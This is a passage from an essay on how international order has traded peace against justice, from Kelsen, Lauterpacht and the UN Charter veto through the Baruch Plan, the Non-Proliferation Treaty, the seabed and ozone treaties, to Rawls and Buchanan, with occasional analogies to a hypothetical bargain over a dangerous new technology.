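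Kelsen's court probably could not have avoided questions of justice, either. Kelsen himself held that a legal text usually allows several readings and that choosing among them is a political act, and the judges would have made such choices constantly. Where the law was clear, they would have had to apply it even if it was unfair, because the plan put off a world legislature until much later. A state that objected to the law itself, such as an unequal treaty it had signed under pressure, would have lost its case and had no other lawful way to force a change. Guaranteeing peace through law therefore favours those who benefit from existing law.

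### Lauterpacht's two aims and Niebuhr's order of priority

Hersch Lauterpacht, who had studied under Kelsen in Vienna and later taught at Cambridge, agreed with him that courts should decide disputes between states. He argued the point against Hans Morgenthau, a German jurist who became a leading theorist of power politics. Both men thought that no clear line separates legal disputes from political ones. Morgenthau concluded that everything is ultimately political and that courts should have a small role, while Lauterpacht concluded that judges can decide any dispute, however much national honour is at stake. He cited politically charged cases they had already decided.

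Lauterpacht did not share the scepticism of his teacher, Kelsen. He believed in natural law, meaning moral standards that hold whether or not any state has enacted them, so he could give international law a second purpose that Kelsen's theory could not establish. According to Curran's *The International Legal Order and the Rule of Law*, Lauterpacht and other lawyers of his generation tried to put the individual's right to life and dignity at the centre of international law while preserving peace among states. The Nazis killed nearly all of his family in Poland. In a draft for the British prosecution at the Nuremberg trials, he praised the Charter for placing the individual at the centre of the world's constitutional law.

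Peace and justice are compatible aims when a government that murders its own people also invades its neighbours, but they can conflict when a government is brutal at home and peaceful abroad, because protecting its victims may then require breaking the peace. The law of Nuremberg shows that the victors ranked peace higher. Curran credits Lauterpacht with drafting Article 6 of the tribunal's charter, which made aggressive war and crimes against humanity punishable. Yet under that article the judges could punish crimes against humanity only if they were connected with aggressive war or war crimes. The tribunal therefore left largely unpunished what the Nazis did to German Jews before the war. Individuals had gained protection in international law, but mainly as a by-product of the law against war.

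The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr ranked the two aims in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, published in the same year as Kelsen's book. "Order precedes justice in the strategy of government", he wrote (quoted in Russell, 2004, *Order and Justice in International Relations*). He added that only an order that includes justice can bring a stable peace, because an unjust order quickly provokes the resentment and rebellion that destroy it.

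Niebuhr's first claim puts order before justice only in time, not in importance. His second, like Kadelbach's, is a prediction. It is doubtful that an unjust order collapses "quickly", since colonial empires lasted for generations, though few people would now call them just. If an unjust order can last for a century, the prospect of its eventual collapse gives its rulers little reason to reform it, and the people living under it need an argument for reform that does not depend on that collapse.

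### What Article 1(1) of the Charter subordinates

Delegates of fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the Charter of the United Nations, working from a draft that the great powers had prepared at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington the year before. The first purpose listed in the Charter is "to maintain international peace and security". To that end, the organization is to take "effective collective measures" to prevent and remove threats to the peace and to suppress aggression. It is also to bring about the settlement of disputes by peaceful means, "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law".

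That last phrase applies only to the second method, so a settlement must conform to justice and law, but Article 1(1) puts no such condition on collective measures. Suppose one state seizes a valley from another, and the Security Council orders both to stop shooting and hold their positions. The order leaves the valley with the aggressor for the time being. Article 1(1) does not make the order improper, even if everyone on the Council believes that the valley belongs to the victim. The victim can pursue its claim through the second method, under which any settlement must be just, but the occupier can refuse to settle.

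The Dumbarton Oaks draft of Article 1(1) of the United Nations Charter did not mention justice. The four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) added it in a joint amendment, reproduced in *Defining International Aggression*, which called for disputes to be settled "with due regard for principles of justice and international law". The conference strengthened "due regard" to "conformity" but left the phrase attached to the settlement of disputes.

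Egypt and other smaller states tried to move the Charter's reference to justice forward, so that it would apply to the maintenance of peace as a whole, including collective measures. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had put off war for a year by agreeing that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia. The smaller states feared that a council of great powers with no duty to be just might do the same to another small country. The great powers replied that the Council had to act like a policeman, who breaks up a fight first and asks who started it afterwards. If justice were a condition of enforcement, an aggressor could delay the Council by arguing about the merits of its cause. The proposal fell short of the two-thirds majority the conference required.

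The policeman analogy is a good argument for acting first and judging later, but a weaker one for leaving justice out of enforcement altogether, because a policeman acts under law and has to bring the people he arrests before a court. The Charter provides for the International Court of Justice, but as Patrono points out, the drafters did not adopt Kelsen's idea of building peace around compulsory jurisdiction. In the valley case, the Council can make the victim stop fighting even though no court can require the occupier to answer the victim's claim.

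Other parts of the Charter qualify this reading. The law professor Maxwell Chibundu counts at least seven purposes in its preamble and first two articles, including human rights, the equality of states and better standards of life. Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the organization's purposes, so a lawyer could argue that respect for human rights limits the sanctions it may impose. Chibundu was speaking on a panel with Sellers (2017), who argues in *The Purpose of International Law Is to Advance Justice* that peace is a product of justice and therefore secondary to it. As an account of what the drafters intended, that fits poorly with the wording of Article 1(1). But Sellers is mainly arguing about why law deserves obedience, and no drafting record could refute that argument.

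### The veto

Under the League, nearly every member of the Council could block a decision, because most decisions needed unanimity. The Charter limited that power to five states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members could be bound by decisions they had voted against. For most of the world, this was a bigger surrender of state consent than the League had ever required, and the five made no equivalent concession.

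Defenders of the veto argue that it prevents war between the great powers. If the Security Council could order military action against the Soviet Union or the United States to keep the peace, carrying out the order would mean a world war. The veto keeps the Council from starting one. It also gave the strongest states a reason to join and stay. The League had failed to do this. The United States never joined, Japan and Germany withdrew in 1933, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939.

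The voting rules follow the same division as Article 1(1). Any party to a dispute, including a permanent member, must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but a permanent member may vote on enforcement in its own case. The drafters thus applied the old principle that nobody should be their own judge only to recommendations, not to binding decisions.

Many delegates at San Francisco objected that the veto still reached too far because a permanent member outside a dispute could block attempts to settle it peacefully. The sponsors answered that an early step, such as an investigation, might eventually lead to enforcement, and that they could not be expected to begin that process against their will. Australia moved to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto, but the motion failed, with ten delegations in favour, twenty against and fifteen abstaining. During the debates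 Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy in front of them. The three states with the dangerous technology likewise offer a choice between their terms and no agreement.

A critic who puts justice first can accept that the Council should never order a war against a great power, but still object that the veto protects much more than that. A permanent member can use it to shield an ally from sanctions, keep a new state out of the organization or stop a resolution that merely asks for a withdrawal. In a single week in 1956, Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to leave Egyptian territory, and the Soviet Union vetoed one for its own troops to leave Hungary, though neither resolution ordered military action. The people harmed are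 those whose government, or whose invader, has an ally among the five permanent members, and they never agreed to this arrangement. It also has no end date, since any amendment to the Charter needs the ratification of all five.

Defenders of the veto can reply that sanctions against an ally may also escalate, and that the five permanent members would have refused a narrower veto. The second reply is probably true of 1945, at least for the United States and the Soviet Union. It explains why the other states had to accept the terms, but it doesn't show that peace required them. A veto limited to coercive measures against the permanent members themselves would have removed the danger of a world war ordered by the Council. A broader veto needs a separate justification, either that it prevents escalation or that the five would have stayed out without it. Steven Ratner later judged the veto by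 his standard of thin justice, which counts basic human rights as well as peace, whereas the sponsors at San Francisco had argued almost entirely about peace.

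## 1946 to 1994: treaties on nuclear weapons, seabed mining and the ozone layer

The delegates at San Francisco signed the Charter in June 1945, six weeks before the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Most had never heard of the weapon. In January 1946 the General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. It asked the commission how to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments and how to protect states that complied from those that cheated.

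Over the next half-century, governments negotiated rules for nuclear weapons, deep seabed mining and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only the nuclear talks were mainly about preventing war. The seabed and ozone treaties are relevant to the dispute between peace and justice because they tested whether fair terms help or hinder an agreement that works only if nearly every country joins.

### The Baruch Plan: inspection first, disarmament later

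Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented the American plan on June 14, 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's text of his speech, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any private or national plant that could make bomb material would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended.

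The plan had a fixed order:

1. States would agree on the control system, renounce the bomb and set punishments for violations.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take over dangerous plants, in stages that its charter would specify.
3. Once the system was working effectively, the manufacture of bombs would stop, the United States would dispose of the ones it had, and the authority would receive full information on producing atomic energy.

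Baruch also wanted to suspend the Security Council veto for atomic violations, since a permanent member could otherwise build a bomb and block its own punishment.

The United States wanted to disarm last because its troops were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. It would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. But the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its plants while the United States still had its bombs. The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have abandoned the process halfway without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", even though the plan would have removed the Soviet Union's formal veto.

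Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a plan that put the ban first. States would ban the bomb at once, destroy all stocks within three months, and punish violators under their own laws. The veto would stay. In February 1947, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he called the American proposals one-sided and said they aimed at a monopoly. He complained that they postponed the ban indefinitely by first requiring a broad system of control that nobody had yet worked out.

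Gromyko's sequence was no fairer, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In July 1946 he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported at the time. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned Moscow that this position made the Soviet Union look opposed to verification. Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies the next month, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers.

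The American and Soviet plans both ended with no state owning a bomb, so the two governments agreed on equality as a final goal but disagreed about who would be vulnerable during the transition. Two earlier American proposals offered a gentler transition. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a State Department plan of December 1945 that let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, on which Baruch based his plan, would have spread atomic plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the international authority collapsed.

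A fairer sequence would probably not have been enough. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The failure is therefore poor evidence either that unfair terms cause agreements to fail or that a demand for fairness ended the world's chance of peace.

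Chesterman (2026) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the attempt to internationalize atomic energy continued in more modest forms of oversight. The main one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants but does not run them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, article by article

Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the end of 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to keep any more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Of all real agreements, it most resembles the offer from the three states with the dangerous technology. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) provides the full text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

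Article IX of the NPT divides the parties into nuclear-weapon states, which had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and all others. Like the 1624 reference date in the Peace of Westphalia, this cutoff is easy to apply and avoids argument about who deserves what. But the Westphalian date treated Catholics and Protestants alike, while the NPT's date gives five states a status that no other state can ever acquire.

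Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. The five give up little by agreeing to this, since states with a rare weapon seldom want to share it. The article does not limit how many weapons they may build or keep. Under Article II, the other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, which the treaty does not require of the five.

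In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of every party to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the more generously states apply Article IV, the closer some parties come to a weapon that Article II forbids them.

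Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses equality between states with and without nuclear weapons. It commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general disarmament. The article sets no deadline for disarmament, does not specify a number of weapons, and provides for no inspections. A state with thousands of nuclear weapons can therefore keep them and say that it is still willing to negotiate, while a state that builds one bomb in breach of Article II has clearly broken the treaty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice read the duty more strictly, advising unanimously that states must also bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion, though it could not set a deadline.

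The NPT thus limited the spread of nuclear weapons at once and left disarmament for later. The United Nations General Assembly presented it that way in a 1968 resolution that commended the treaty, affirmed the sovereign equality of states, and said that disarmament measures must follow "as soon as possible". On that reading, peace was the primary goal only in the sense that it came first in time.

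The later obligations of the five nuclear-weapon states were hard to enforce. Under Article VIII, any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can block an amendment. The other parties had one source of leverage, because Article X set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority would decide how long to extend the treaty. They could have granted short extensions, each conditional on progress in disarmament. In 1995 they instead extended the treaty indefinitely, in return for political commitments that included further steps on disarmament.

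### India's objection and the defenders' reply

The General Assembly approved the resolution commending the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1969 reprint). India, which never joined the treaty, abstained, as did Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and France, according to the list of votes published by the IAEA.

Indian diplomats had helped shape a 1965 General Assembly resolution that called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. They thought the finished treaty lacked this balance, because it stopped weapons from spreading to new countries but let the five nuclear powers expand their arsenals. India also had a particular reason to resent the cut-off date. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so the treaty would have permanently granted India's rival a nuclear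 status that it denied to India. After India's own weapons tests in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in an essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

The charge that the treaty discriminates is hard to rebut. The five nuclear-weapon states did not earn their status by restraint or good government, and the treaty contains no claim that they did. But the inequality could end either with more states acquiring bombs or with the five giving theirs up, so India's complaint about unequal obligations supports disarmament at least as well as it supports an Indian bomb. India's security argument would give it a reason for a bomb even if nobody cared about equality. The same argument gave Pakistan a reason too, and Pakistan tested its own weapons less than three weeks after India did.

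Defenders of the treaty reply that equal access to the bomb would make almost everyone less safe. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation under President Carter, made a similar argument in "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (1985). A state that renounces the bomb also gets its neighbours' promise to do the same in return. Argentina, for example, has more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than from a French one. This explains why most non-nuclear states joined a treaty that ranks them below five others, although some also joined under pressure from allies.

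The record since 1970 partly supports this reply. President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991. It is unclear how much of this the treaty achieved, because many states could rely on American or Soviet protection, and others found that a bomb was not worth building.

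Even if the NPT deserves most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, that does not justify everything the treaty allows. It may be dangerous for a tenth state to have the bomb, but that is no reason for the first to keep thousands of them, or to keep them forever. India's later treatment makes the treaty's unequal terms harder to defend. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, exempted India from its usual ban on civilian nuclear trade with states that lack full inspections. India gained much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that Article IV offers without renouncing nuclear weapons under Article II. Countries that had accepted the unequal terms could fairly ask what they had received in return.

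### The bargain after 2026

The members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The eleventh review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

A dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The final draft included a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-inspected nuclear facilities. Both sides had real grievances, since the IAEA's board had found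 Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the NPT, had bombed a non-nuclear member of the treaty.

The removal of disarmament language from the draft reveals more about the bargain of 1968. The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled in public about one another's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific commitments. The deleted passages stressed the urgency of disarmament, criticised expanding arsenals, and affirmed that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The last of these is the clearest statement that the inequality was meant to be temporary. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, had already expired.

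Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned the five afterwards that it was wrong to expect others to keep their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons if the five did not keep theirs to disarm. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Kimball likewise finds that governments still support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out. Iran may be the first test of Nakamitsu's warning. In September 2026 the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged violations to the Security Council, according to Diao and Shadati (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and in November a powerful clerical body called for a review of Iran's membership in the treaty. By November 23 members of parliament had registered bills to withdraw, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. Iran's reasons mostly concern attacks and threats, however, so its withdrawal would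 not show that slow disarmament had driven it out.

In 2017, 122 non-nuclear states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. Its first review conference closed in December 2026 with a plan to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty is fair to all its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined and it has so far removed no weapons. The NPT treats its 191 members unequally, yet few new states have acquired the bomb in the more than fifty years it has been in force.

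### Hedley Bull: what order is for

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who taught at Oxford, set out the general theory behind bargains like the NPT in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He defined order as a pattern of activity that sustains the basic goals of social life, which are security against violence, the keeping of promises and stable possession of things. Regularity alone is not enough, since people can fight each other in regular ways. A society of states has versions of these basic goals, and also aims to preserve the system of states and the independence of its members.

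Bull includes peace on his list but does not put it first. States have sometimes gone to war to stop one power from dominating the rest, and Bull counted such wars as a way of maintaining order. Someone who ranks order above justice could therefore support a war that someone who puts peace first would reject. The two views mostly agree about nuclear weapons, because a large nuclear war would destroy the society of states as well as the peace.

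Bull separated several kinds of justice because they threaten order to different degrees. States demand justice for themselves when they ask for equal rights or an end to colonial rule. The existing order can accommodate these claims because it already rests on states recognizing one another as sovereign. Claims on behalf of individuals are more disruptive, because if every person has rights that outsiders may enforce, no government is safe from interference. A society of states is least able to meet claims on behalf of humanity as a whole, such as a worldwide redistribution of wealth.

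How much disorder a just change causes also depends on who agrees with it. Bull argued that a change backed by a broad consensus, including among the great powers, may cause only local and temporary disorder, and may even strengthen international order. Without that consensus, people who demand justice must either wait or be prepared to break the peace.

Bull accepted that order has a kind of priority, because people can hardly pursue other values without it, but he denied that it should always take precedence over justice. People need some order, but not necessarily the present one, which may protect their lives and possessions badly. Order among states is also valuable only as a means to order among human beings, whom Bull regarded as the ultimate members of the society of all mankind. And the stakes vary. A colonized people may reasonably judge its freedom worth a local war, even if nobody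 could reasonably judge a fairer tariff worth one. Bull described conservatives who always choose order, revolutionaries who always choose justice and liberals who deny that the two conflict, but he thought that each case had to be decided on its merits.

His theory supports the NPT's aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but does not support making the privileges of the treaty's five recognized nuclear states permanent. It also fits the case of India, which used its own tests to take the status that the treaty denied it. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, they fought a limited war in 1999, and within ten years the great powers had allowed India to take part in nuclear trade.

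Bull's reliance on consensus is a weakness, because if a just change is safe only when the great powers accept it, they can make any claim against themselves dangerous by rejecting it. His condition helps predict when justice can be pursued with little risk to peace. But it doesn't help a delegate decide whether a claim that the powerful reject is worth the risk, which is why Bull had to resort to judging each case.

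### The seabed: fair shares without the miners

In the 1960s, mining companies became interested in potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Only a few industrial countries could hope to collect them. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that those countries might divide the seabed among themselves and use it for weapons. He proposed treating the seabed as the "common heritage of mankind".

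The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea put this idea into law. Part XI declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim any of it. An International Seabed Authority acts for humanity as a whole and must share the financial benefits from mining equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. Distributive justice was the main purpose of this regime, whereas in the NPT it had been a promise for later.

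Under the 1982 rules, an American company that wanted to mine the seabed had to survey two sites of equal estimated value and let the Authority choose one to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The American company then had to pay $1 million a year until production began, and charges on production afterwards. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market, the company had to sell it the technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". Developing countries mining a reserved site could require the same of the company. Governments would lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine, and the Authority would cap output to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

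Supporters of mandatory technology transfer argued that an equal right to mine is of little use to a country that has no means of mining. Opponents replied that a company would have to equip its own competitor, and that firms would not invest in technology they might be forced to sell. The Reagan administration also objected because the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council, and because a majority at a later conference could amend the mining rules and bind members that had voted against the change.

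The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and, like Britain and West Germany, refused to sign. Other industrial states signed but did not ratify. Several of these states passed their own mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. In November 1993 the convention received the sixtieth ratification it needed to take effect, but almost all sixty came from developing countries. These countries had won rules for sharing seabed mining, but all the potential miners were outside the convention.

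Negotiators then rewrote Part XI before it came into force. The agreement of July 1994, which the General Assembly adopted by 121 votes to none, removed the following:

- the duty to sell technology, which it replaced with purchases on the open market, joint ventures and a general duty to cooperate
- the limits on production
- the duty of governments to finance the Enterprise, which would now begin through joint ventures
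- the $1 million annual fee
- the power of a review conference to impose amendments on states that had rejected them

It also guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Council and let groups of states with special interests, such as the main consumers of the metals, block the Council's decisions. It kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and the duty to share benefits.

Germany joined within months, and Japan, France, China, Britain and Russia followed by 1997. The convention now has about 170 parties. The United States still has not ratified it, although it got nearly everything it asked for. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law rather than through the Authority.

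The ambitious fairness terms of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea probably did drive away the states whose participation mattered most. But two other things had changed by the time those terms were revised in 1994. Metal prices had disappointed investors, so developing countries were giving up shares in an industry that did not exist, and the end of the Cold War had weakened support for state-run enterprises. The concessions also achieved less than their defenders might suggest. Thirty years later, the International Seabed Authority had issued contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, so there were no mining profits to share. The United States had objected most loudly to the 1982 terms and still had not joined, which suggests that it objected to more than the terms.

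### The ozone layer: time and money

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs break down in the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal on a protocol that would halve the use of the main CFCs in industrial countries by the end of the 1990s.

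Industrial countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer, and poorer countries also wanted refrigerators. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol therefore let developing countries delay complying for ten years, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. Americans were using more than a kilogram each. China and India still refused to join. They argued that they would eventually have to buy costly substitutes from the companies that had profited from CFCs, and they asked for money and technology.

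The two countries' refusal to join the protocol mattered because of their size. They had about 2 billion people in 1990, and if each person had used the protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms a year, they would have consumed 600,000 tonnes annually, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986. Outside the protocol, their consumption could have exceeded even that amount.

In June 1990, in London, the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs entirely. They also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries would pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. If replacing the machinery in a Chinese refrigerator factory cost $2 million more than keeping the old process, the fund could pay the difference. Rich and poor countries received equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. The parties set the first budget at $160 million for three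 years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The dates fit two explanations of why China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. The usual one is that fair terms persuaded them. The grace period alone had failed, both governments had said what they wanted, and both joined after getting much of it. The other is that they joined to avoid trade restrictions. Article 4 restricted trade with countries that stayed out, first in the chemicals and later in products containing them, and important parts of these restrictions were due to take effect around 1993. By then, a country that hoped to export refrigerators had good reason to join, with or without a fund to help it comply. The fund was probably necessary for China and India to join when they did, but nobody can say whether it would have worked without the trade restrictions. Not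 every developing country needed it, since Mexico ratified in 1988, before the fund existed.

Bargaining power seems to explain why rich countries agreed to pay into the fund at all. China and India could demand money because they could undo everyone else's work, and that threat would have worked whoever had caused the damage. But small developing countries, whose emissions hardly mattered, could also have their extra costs paid. A principle of fairness better explains why rich countries paid for these countries, which had no bargaining power.

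*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) calls the Montreal Protocol "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history". Every UN member state has joined, and the parties have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. In a UN-backed assessment in 2022, scientists projected that the ozone layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. In 2018, however, scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

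The Montreal Protocol was negotiated under easier conditions than the other regimes. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes. Rich countries could expect fewer skin cancers at home whatever other countries did. In Bull's terms, the great powers already agreed that the change was desirable, so the remaining dispute was about who should pay.

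### What three cases can show

In each case, the states that could make the agreement useless by staying out got much of what they wanted in the final terms. These were the nuclear powers in 1968, the mining countries in 1982, and China and India in 1990. This leverage is a better guide to who joined than fairness alone, since states joined the NPT despite its unequal terms, and generous terms did not bring the mining states into the law of the sea. Justice was best served over the ozone layer, where some of the states with a claim to better treatment also had the power to insist on it.

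The treaties also suggest that a promise of later equality is worth having when it comes with a deadline and the other parties can withhold something if the deadline is missed. The Montreal Protocol let poorer countries delay some obligations for a fixed period, and rich countries could withhold money or trade if they missed the deadline. Under the NPT, the strongest states could delay theirs with no end date, and after 1995 the other parties had little left to withhold. If the dozen states accept a treaty that lets the three keep their technology for now, they would do well to insist on a date and hold back something the three still need.

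Three cases cannot establish any of this firmly, because they differ in many ways besides the fairness of their terms, including the cost of substitutes, the number of companies involved and the state of the Cold War. Peace was at stake only in the nuclear case, so the success of the ozone fund does not show that a similar fund would persuade a state to give up a weapon it thinks it needs to survive. No number of cases could settle which goal matters more. Someone who puts peace first could recommend fair terms purely as a means to peace if they always attracted more members, and someone who puts justice first could say that unequal terms wronged the people under them even if those terms had kept the peace for a century.

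The danger was also unusually visible in two of the cases. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima before Baruch spoke, and scientists had measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica before governments met in Montreal. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. In that case, states would have to agree on how serious the danger is and on who should bear the burden of avoiding it, and a state that doubts the danger will be less willing to accept unequal treatment to prevent it.

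## 1999 to 2006: Buchanan's argument that justice includes peace

When Hedley Bull wrote about order and justice in 1977, few philosophers worked on justice between countries. The British philosopher Brian Barry had written in 1965 that the problem of establishing a peaceful order overshadowed all others in relations between states. By the early 2000s, universities taught courses on global justice. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* dealt with a single society, took up relations between societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). The American philosopher Allen Buchanan criticized that book the next year and then published his own theory, in which preventing war is one of the things justice requires.

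### Rawls's society of peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls asks how a just liberal society should behave towards others. He imagines representatives of different peoples agreeing on rules without knowing how large, populous or powerful their own people is. A people, in his sense, has a common government, what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", and a moral nature, meaning that it will offer other peoples fair terms and keep to them if they do the same.

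Rawls thinks the representatives would choose eight principles. Peoples are free, independent and equal. They must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and observe limits on how they fight. They must also honour human rights and help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having decent institutions.

Some non-liberal societies can be full members. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country with no aggressive aims. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but it lets people practise other religions, consults the groups within it before making decisions, and respects a short list of human rights, including rights to life, personal property and freedom from slavery. Rawls calls such a society decent and holds that liberal societies may not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change. "Outlaw states",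 which attack others or violate human rights, have no such protection.

Rawls also limits what richer peoples owe to poorer ones. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One industrializes and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls sees no reason to tax the first for the benefit of the second if both can support decent institutions. But within a liberal society, he would allow economic inequalities only if they benefited the worst-off.

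Rawls therefore requires a minimum of justice inside every society and asks for peace and mutual respect above that minimum. A religious test for high office is unjust by his liberal principles, but in his imaginary country of Kazanistan it gives outsiders no ground for interfering. Nagel, in *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", thinks this is a mistake, and finds it surprising that equal respect should lead liberals to tolerate governments that deny it to their own citizens. He thinks only individuals, not peoples, deserve respect in their own right. He accepts that liberal states have good practical reasons not to impose their institutions on others, but thinks they do nothing wrong by favouring change.

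Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, described Rawls's principles as rules for "a vanished Westphalian world". He accepted Rawls's thought experiment as a plausible way of choosing principles for relations between states, but argued that the representatives in it would choose different principles if they considered two facts that Rawls had neglected.

Buchanan argues that the world has its own basic structure, made up of shared rules on matters like trade, property and lending. For instance, these rules let whoever controls a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, even if they took power in a coup, and later governments must repay the loans. Nagel notes that the philosopher Thomas Pogge particularly emphasizes these two rules because they help to sustain authoritarian states. A representative who might turn out to speak for the people of such a country would presumably want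 some say over the rules and a principle of distributive justice to govern them, but Rawls offered only a duty of assistance.

The population of a state is often not a "people" in Rawls's sense. A representative of Yugoslavia in 1990 would have had to speak for Serbs, Croats, Bosniaks, Albanians and others, some of whom were about to fight one another. Rawls's principles give little guidance on what a government owes its minorities beyond basic human rights, or on when a group may secede.

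Rawls could answer that he was describing an ideal, and that a theory of how well-ordered peoples should treat each other need not settle what to do about Yugoslavia. This seems a fair defence of the book, but Rawls would be conceding much of Buchanan's argument about law, since treaties have to work among the states that exist. Buchanan's criticism also matters to people who care mainly about peace, because most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, and rules that only keep states from attacking each other don't address much of the killing.

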